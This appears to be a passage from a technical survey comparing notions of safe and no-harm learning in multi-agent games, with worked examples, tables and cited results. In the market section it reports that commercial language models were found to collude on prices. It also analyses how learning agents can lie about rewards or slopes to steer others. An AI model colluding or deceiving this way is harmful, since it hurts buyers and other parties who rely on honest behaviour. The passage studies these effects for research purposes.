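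Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step of this kind lowers neither objective. The proof covers one agent's update, so it does not rule out losses caused by other agents' updates. Protecting the average also does not protect every agent. Suppose agent 1 gains 2 from a step and agent 2 loses 1. The average rises by 0.5, so FCGrad detects no conflict, but the step fails Balduzzi's test.

The experiments used three games. In Unfair Coins, an agent gets 1 for collecting any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin matches the other agent's colour. Green coins make up 15 of every 16. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some of the four agents spend time removing waste, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, four agents share apples that stop growing back if they pick too many. The table shows the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all agents get the same return.

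| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Average return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad's average return was about as high as that of agents trained only on the average, and its worst-off agent did better than the worst-off agent under any other method. In Unfair Coins, equality requires the green agent to give up some green coins to the red one. These results, over four random seeds, are good for fairness, but they do not rule out losses to individual agents during training.

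### A standstill in the prisoner's dilemma

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, every step by either agent is unsafe. If both agents strictly follow Balduzzi's condition, neither moves, so the outcome depends only on where they start.

| Starting probabilities of cooperating | Losses if both obey the rule | Losses after ordinary gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
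| 1 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the standstill gives each agent an average loss of 1.5, which is lower than with learning. But the rule preserves both exploitation and cooperation. It would also keep the two sellers in the earlier example at their collusive price of 6, since every price cut harms the rival.

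Larger networks would not help, because agent 1's parameters affect both losses only through its probability of cooperating, so the two gradients remain exactly opposed. FCGrad stalls for the same reason, since cooperating less lowers agent 1's own loss and raises the average loss. In games with many situations, such as Cleanup, an agent can change its behaviour in one situation and not another, so projection can leave a nonzero step.

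The standstill occurs because each agent controls only its own probability. If a single trainer could adjust both probabilities, the gradients would be (1, −2) and (−2, 1). PCGrad would change them to (−0.6, −1.2) and (−1.2, −0.6), and subtracting either one raises both probabilities. The trainer would therefore reach full cooperation from any starting point.

### What the agents have to tell each other

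An agent applying Balduzzi's rule needs each of the other agents' rewards separately to estimate how its own parameters affect each reward. FCGrad needs only the average reward, though Kim and Sycara still assume that agents share their rewards. A developer who trains one network on many tasks already has this information, and the main drawback is higher memory use. For the largest Qwen model, Hoang and colleagues needed 85.9 gigabytes to resolve conflicts over the whole network, compared with 60.5 for ordinary training. Resolving conflicts in one part of the network at a time reduced this to 61.3.

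Separate agents may also lie. Exaggerating the size of a harm achieves nothing under Balduzzi's rule, which depends only on the sign of the inner product. But if agent 1 controls a single number, agent 2 can stop agent 1 from changing it by falsely claiming to be harmed by the change. A no-harm rule lets agent 2 do this without paying anything, whereas under a Clarke payment, an agent whose claim changes the decision pays for what the others lose.

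When agent 1 controls several numbers and projects its gradient, agent 2 can also steer it by lying about its slopes. Suppose agent 1's gradient is (1, 0) and agent 2's true slopes in the same two numbers are (−1, 1). If agent 2 reports honestly, agent 1 follows (0.5, 0.5), and agent 2's loss stays the same. If agent 2 reports (−2, 1), agent 1 follows (0.2, 0.4). Agent 2's loss now falls at a rate of 0.2, and agent 1's progress drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

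Agent 2 can manipulate FCGrad with a simpler lie, by understating every reward by the same amount. This changes no gradients but makes the average return look lower. Agent 1 may then conclude that it is better off than average and prioritize the average return over its own whenever the two objectives conflict.

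## Other meanings of safe and well-behaved learning

A no-harm rule does not protect the agent that follows it from others that lie to it or exploit it. In research on learning in games, "safe" often means that the learner itself is protected, even if it harms others. Other criteria protect all the parties to an agreement, or whoever the designer has in mind. Some only require that learning go well or converge, without protecting anyone in particular.

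### Protecting the learner

An agent's *security level* is the best average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, write it as

max over πᵢ of [ min over π₋ᵢ of Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ],

where πᵢ is agent i's strategy, π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' strategies and Vᵢ is agent i's average payoff. The minimum covers the worst case, in which the others coordinate against agent i even at a cost to themselves.

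In 1995 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called a learning rule safe if it guarantees at least this payoff. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, made safety one of three requirements for an agent that plays the same two-player game many times:

- *Targeted optimality*: against any opponent from a chosen class, the agent averages as much as the best response to that opponent.
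- *Compatibility*: against a copy of itself, it averages at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium Pareto-dominates.
- *Safety*: against any opponent at all, it averages at least its security level.

The agent may fall short by a small margin ε and may fail with a small probability δ. The number of rounds it needs must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs.

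In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. If the chosen class consists of opponents that cooperate with a fixed probability, an agent that always defects meets all three requirements. Defecting is the best response to every opponent in the class, two copies of the agent each get 1, which is the payoff in the only Nash equilibrium, and the agent never gets less than its security level, which is also 1.

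Yet learning to defect harms the other agent at every step. If agents 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities x and y, their payoffs are 1 − x + 3y and 1 − y + 3x. When agent 1 lowers x, its own payoff rises by the same amount and agent 2's falls by three times that amount.

Conversely, an agent can do no harm and still be unsafe in Powers and Shoham's sense. A no-harm rule would keep an exploited cooperator at a payoff of 0, which is below its security level.

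Balduzzi's safe games combine the two ideas. With convex losses and a fixed feasible set for each agent, gradient learning in a safe game leads to a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium gives each agent at least its security level, because the best response to what the others actually do yields at least as much as the best response to the worst they could do. But this result depends on every agent following its gradient, whereas Powers and Shoham's guarantee holds against any opponent.

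Their own algorithm can harm its opponent. It begins with BullyMixed, which commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff once the opponent has adapted. In their version of the game of Chicken, each agent gets 0 if both dare and 2 if both yield. If only one dares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. BullyMixed always dares, and an opponent that learns to yield gets 1. This equals the opponent's security level, so both agents count as safe.

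If the opponent seems to be using fixed probabilities, the algorithm switches to a best response. If the algorithm's average payoff drops below its security level, it switches to the strategy that guarantees that level. In a tournament against ten other strategies over a wide range of games, it had the highest average payoff against every opponent except copies of itself.

### Rationality, convergence and regret

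In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Bowling and Veloso (2001) proposed two different tests. A learner is *rational* if it settles on a best response whenever the other agents settle on fixed strategies. It is *convergent* if it always settles on a fixed strategy. Their algorithm learns quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning. They proved that it is rational and found in experiments on several games that it converges.

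Rationality is incompatible with doing no harm in the prisoner's dilemma. Against an agent that always cooperates, a rational learner has to learn to defect, and each step toward defection lowers the cooperator's payoff. A learner that obeys the no-harm rule never changes its probability of cooperating, so it converges immediately but is not rational.

Powers and Shoham doubt that convergence is worth requiring. Two agents that take turns daring in Chicken average 2.5 each. If both instead dare independently with the same fixed probability, they average at most about 2.08 each.

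*No-regret learning*, which also underlies Roughgarden's limits on total cost, requires no convergence. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, define an agent's *external regret* over T rounds as

R = max over a of Σₜ [ u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ) ],

where aₜ is the agent's action in round t, bₜ is its partner's action, and u is the agent's payoff. R is what the agent missed by not keeping to the best single action, and an agent has no regret if R/T shrinks to zero or below, whatever the partner does.

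An agent that does about as well as the best single action is safe in Fudenberg and Levine's sense. Whatever the partner did, some single action would have averaged at least the agent's security level, so the agent reaches that level too.

Having no regret does not imply doing no harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so each round of cooperation adds 1 to an agent's regret. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore shrink toward zero.

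This can hurt the learner as well. The strategy Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous action. An agent that always cooperates with it averages 3, while a no-regret learner averages about 1. Powers and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that an agent's actions do not affect what its partner does later. Balduzzi's test also holds the other agents fixed, but it counts their losses, so it would stop an agent from switching to defection.

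Loftin and colleagues combine no-regret learning with a form of cooperation. Their agents start by following a convention, a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. They switch to an ordinary no-regret method if following the convention loses them too much payoff. This helps when a game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The agents also need to share a convention. Loftin and colleagues point out that one group could open with a secret sequence of actions and refuse to cooperate with anyone who did not know it.

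### Dominated choices and collusion

An agent can have no regret and still make clearly wasteful choices. In a constructed example, two agents alternate between a café and a station, and each gets 10 if they meet and nothing if they don't. On station days, agent 1 takes a pointless detour that reduces its payoff by 1. It averages 9.5, and it would have averaged 5 by always going to the same place, so it has no regret. But going straight to the station would have been better on every station day, and no worse if the other agent had failed to appear.

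*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) defines a property that rules this out. An action is *δ-dominated* up to round t if another action has beaten it in at least a share 1 − δ of the rounds so far. A learner is *domination-avoiding* if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that in the long run it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds. This must hold whatever the other agents do.

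They prove that in any finite game where all the agents have this property, the share of rounds in which an agent plays any action removed by iterated elimination of strictly dominated actions tends to zero. An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the other agents do. Iterated elimination removes every such action, then any that have become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and continues until none are left.

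Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example can each charge 3, 4, 5 or 6. The table gives a seller's earnings.

| Own price | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 5 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| 4 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |

The collusive price of 6 always earns less than 5, and 3 always earns less than 4, so both sellers nearly stop charging 3 and 6. A price of 5 does as well as 4 only when the rival charges 6, so once 6 is rare, 5 is δ-dominated too. Both sellers end up charging 4, the Nash equilibrium.

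Nisan and Zerah prove a similar result for a standard market model in which customers move gradually towards the cheaper of two sellers. If neighbouring allowed prices are at most ε apart and their range includes the competitive price, domination-avoiding sellers charge within 2ε of that price in almost all rounds.

The result matters because some learning programs do collude. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action, usually captured about 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would make. Researchers later found similar collusion between commercial language models. Having no regret isn't enough to prevent collusion, since Nisan and Zerah prove that some no-regret learners can reach arbitrarily high prices if customers have to buy from one of the two sellers.

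Many common learning methods are domination-avoiding, including those with no *internal* regret, meaning that the learner would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Q-learning is not domination-avoiding, because it accounts for future payoffs. A Q-learning seller can learn that a price cut leads to a price war and avoid the cut even though it would raise today's profit.

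Avoiding domination conflicts with doing no harm, and it removes cooperation whether or not that cooperation is desirable. Buyers benefit when domination-avoiding sellers give up the collusive price of 6, which a no-harm rule would preserve. But cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is also dominated, so domination-avoiding agents learn to defect there.

Domination avoidance also rules out some sensible self-interested behavior. In an example from Powers and colleagues, one of an agent's two actions gives it a lower payoff whatever its opponent does. Playing that action repeatedly can still teach the opponent to respond in a way that gives the agent a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Nisan and Zerah regard short-sightedness about such effects as the main limitation of domination-avoiding agents, and expect that sufficiently clever agents will not be domination-avoiding and will be able to collude.

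### Improving on a default for everyone

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for agreements that protect every party. In their main example, two countries both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert or refrain and whether to raise an army. A country is always better off with an army than without one, so by default both representatives raise armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war.

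The countries can instead tell their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices, but a clash is harmless because there are no armies.

| Choices | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
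| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the general definition, Γ is the original game and Γˢ is a version in which the players have restricted their representatives' options or changed their goals. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome when representatives play Γ, and let **u** be the list of the original players' payoffs. Γˢ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on Γ if

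**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality applies to each player separately.

"Safe" here means that nobody has to predict how the representatives will play. If each demands the desert with probability ¼, which is the equilibrium that treats both countries alike, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. However they play, the change leaves neither country worse off. This guarantee assumes that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

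A safe Pareto improvement is measured against the outcome of default play, while Balduzzi's test compares each step with the current joint action. A safe Pareto improvement can therefore include changes that the step-by-step test forbids. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players can instruct both representatives to cooperate, and both players gain because their representatives would otherwise have defected.

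However, the agreement does not remove harm that was already part of the default. If only Aliceland demands the desert, Bobbesia gets nothing under either set of instructions. Each country's new instructions must apply only if the other country issues matching ones, because a country that disarmed its representative unilaterally would invite invasion. An agent can take a safe step in Balduzzi's sense without any such agreement.

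Later research has extended the idea. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) lets each player submit a program that computes the default outcome and moves to a better one if the default is wasteful. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on commitments that others can check after the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who decides which game other people will play.

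The newest work adds payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have the players choose between labels that mean nothing in themselves. The players commit beforehand to an action and a payment for every combination of labels. One example is a lopsided game of Chicken:

| Player 1, player 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs with labels and payments |
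|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Dare, swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Every new payoff for player 1 is 0.8 times the old one plus 1.2, and player 2's payoffs stay the same. Multiplying by 0.8 and adding 1.2 doesn't change how player 1's choices rank, so neither player has a reason to choose differently. To produce the third row, player 1 actually dares, player 2 swerves, and player 1 hands over 4 of the 6 it receives.

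An outsider's money may be enough when payments between the players are not. Suppose that in a symmetric version of this game daring alone gives 5 instead of 6. The players' payoffs then total 6 in every outcome except mutual daring, where they total −18. The players commit to actions worth a total of 6 in every case and to payments that leave each of them with the original payoffs. If both choose "dare", this leaves a surplus of 24, and they sell the right to that surplus in advance. A buyer who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 would pay up to ⅔ for it. The players share the price whatever happens, and a price of ⅔ raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6. The buyer is making a bet and may lose money.

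Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods, apart from the one with outside buyers, on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine choices per player. Payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since a game can have many of them and the players can argue over how to divide the gains.

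### Limits set by a designer

In reinforcement learning, "safe" usually means that agents respect limits set by their designer. The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each cost Cᵢ at or below a threshold dᵢ. The designer chooses the costs, which might include energy use or the number of collisions.

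A *shield* works on individual actions. Older shields block unsafe actions completely. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, used a probabilistic kind that makes risky actions rarer, and extended it from one agent to several. If π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action a, the shield changes it to

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe),

where P(safe) is the average chance of staying safe under the agent's original probabilities. Suppose an agent would draw more computing time with probability 0.8 and wait with probability 0.2. If drawing is safe with probability 0.25 and waiting is always safe, P(safe) is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The shield lowers the probability of drawing to 0.8 × 0.25/0.4 = 0.5.

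Chatterji and Acar found that shields could steer agents towards one equilibrium rather than another in several small games. When they shielded only one of two agents, the shield also significantly influenced how the other behaved.

Whether any of this prevents harm depends on what the designer lists. One example is the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. One shield treated an action as less safe the more the agent's past rate of choosing it differed from the rate in the game's mixed equilibrium, where both hunters choose at random. Each hunter gets less in that equilibrium than when both hunt the stag, so this shield can discourage the behaviour that is best for both.

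In the earlier example of ten agents and a service that crashed above a total draw of 8 units, a designer who knows the threshold can cap each agent at 0.8 units, which makes full use of the safe capacity. The no-harm test cannot do this. The designer could also count other agents' losses as costs, but a limit on their expected total would still allow harm up to that limit, and would let restraint at one moment offset harm at another.

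### Stable learning among agents that hurt each other

A year after proposing the no-harm definition, Balduzzi worked with colleagues on games that do not meet it. They studied how each agent's own slope changes as any agent's numbers change, arranging these rates in a square table. They split the table into a symmetric part S, whose entries match across the diagonal, and an antisymmetric part A, whose entries have opposite signs across the diagonal. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game and gradient descent settles down. If S is zero everywhere, they call the game *Hamiltonian*, and the agents circle.

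Most games combine the two. The proposed remedy, *symplectic gradient adjustment*, starts from the list **ξ** of each agent's own slopes and replaces it with

**ξ** + λAᵀ**ξ**,

where λ sets the size and sign of the adjustment. In the game with losses xy and −xy, **ξ** is (y, −x) and the adjustment is λ(x, y), which points away from the equilibrium at the origin. Since agents subtract it, they move inwards while they turn. From (1, 1), with a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent goes to (0.9, 1.1) and the squared distance from the origin grows from 2 to 2.02. With λ = 1 the agents go to (0.8, 1), and it shrinks to 1.64.

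That step raises agent 2's loss from −1 to −0.8. No method could avoid this kind of harm, because the game is zero-sum. A no-harm rule would halt learning here, while the adjustment leads the agents to the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested the adjustment on a small generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Plain gradient descent failed completely, but the adjusted version converged rapidly.

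*Smooth markets* instead restricted the kinds of games it considered. In a smooth market, each agent's loss is a private term, which depends only on its own numbers, plus one term for each other agent it deals with. Whatever one agent loses in a dealing, the other gains. The dealings therefore cancel when all the losses are added up, so one can analyse the group by adding up facts about its members. Under a further assumption, gradient descent in such a market stays within bounds.

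Staying within bounds is not the same as settling down, and Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee both without sometimes behaving absurdly. He calls an algorithm *reasonable* if it meets two conditions:

- It stops only at a *critical point*, where every agent's own slope is zero.
- It almost never ends at a *strict maximum*, a critical point from which every agent could lower its loss by moving either way.

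His counterexample is a smooth market with two agents, whose losses are

ℓ₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + k

ℓ₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − k,

where k = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]. Close to the origin, the terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 push both agents outwards, and the terms in xy make them turn. Far from the origin, the sixth powers push them back. The only critical point is the origin itself, which is a strict maximum. A reasonable algorithm therefore has nowhere to stop. It must either keep moving for ever or drive both losses to infinity.

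Adding a strict minimum does not help much. Letcher changed the losses so that the origin became one, but only within a region that can be as small as one likes, so agents with random starting points will almost always miss it. He also constructed a zero-sum game in which many existing methods, including symplectic gradient adjustment, almost always cycle if their steps are small enough. Whether such cycles occur in the large networks used in practice remains an open question.

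None of this contradicts the guarantee for safe games, because Letcher's market is unsafe even near the origin. At x = 0 and a small positive y, for example, agent 1's step lowers x, which lowers its own loss and raises agent 2's.

### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | Whom it protects | Baseline | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing no harm | Every agent, at each step | The present joint action | How each step affects every agent's loss |
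| Safety as a security level | The learner | The most it can guarantee itself | The learner's own payoffs |
| Rationality and convergence | The learner, once the others settle | The best response to their fixed strategies | The learner's payoffs and how the others play |
| No regret | The learner | The best single action in hindsight | What other actions would have paid, or estimates of it |
| Domination avoidance | The learner, and sometimes outsiders such as buyers | Another action that was nearly always better | What other actions would have paid, or estimates of it |
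| Safe Pareto improvement | Every party to the agreement | The outcome of default play | Everyone's payoffs, and which games people play alike |
| Constraints and shields | Whoever the designer's limits cover | A cost threshold or a list of unsafe states | The costs, or the chance that an action is unsafe |
| Stable dynamics | Nobody in particular | None | How each agent's slope depends on the others' numbers |
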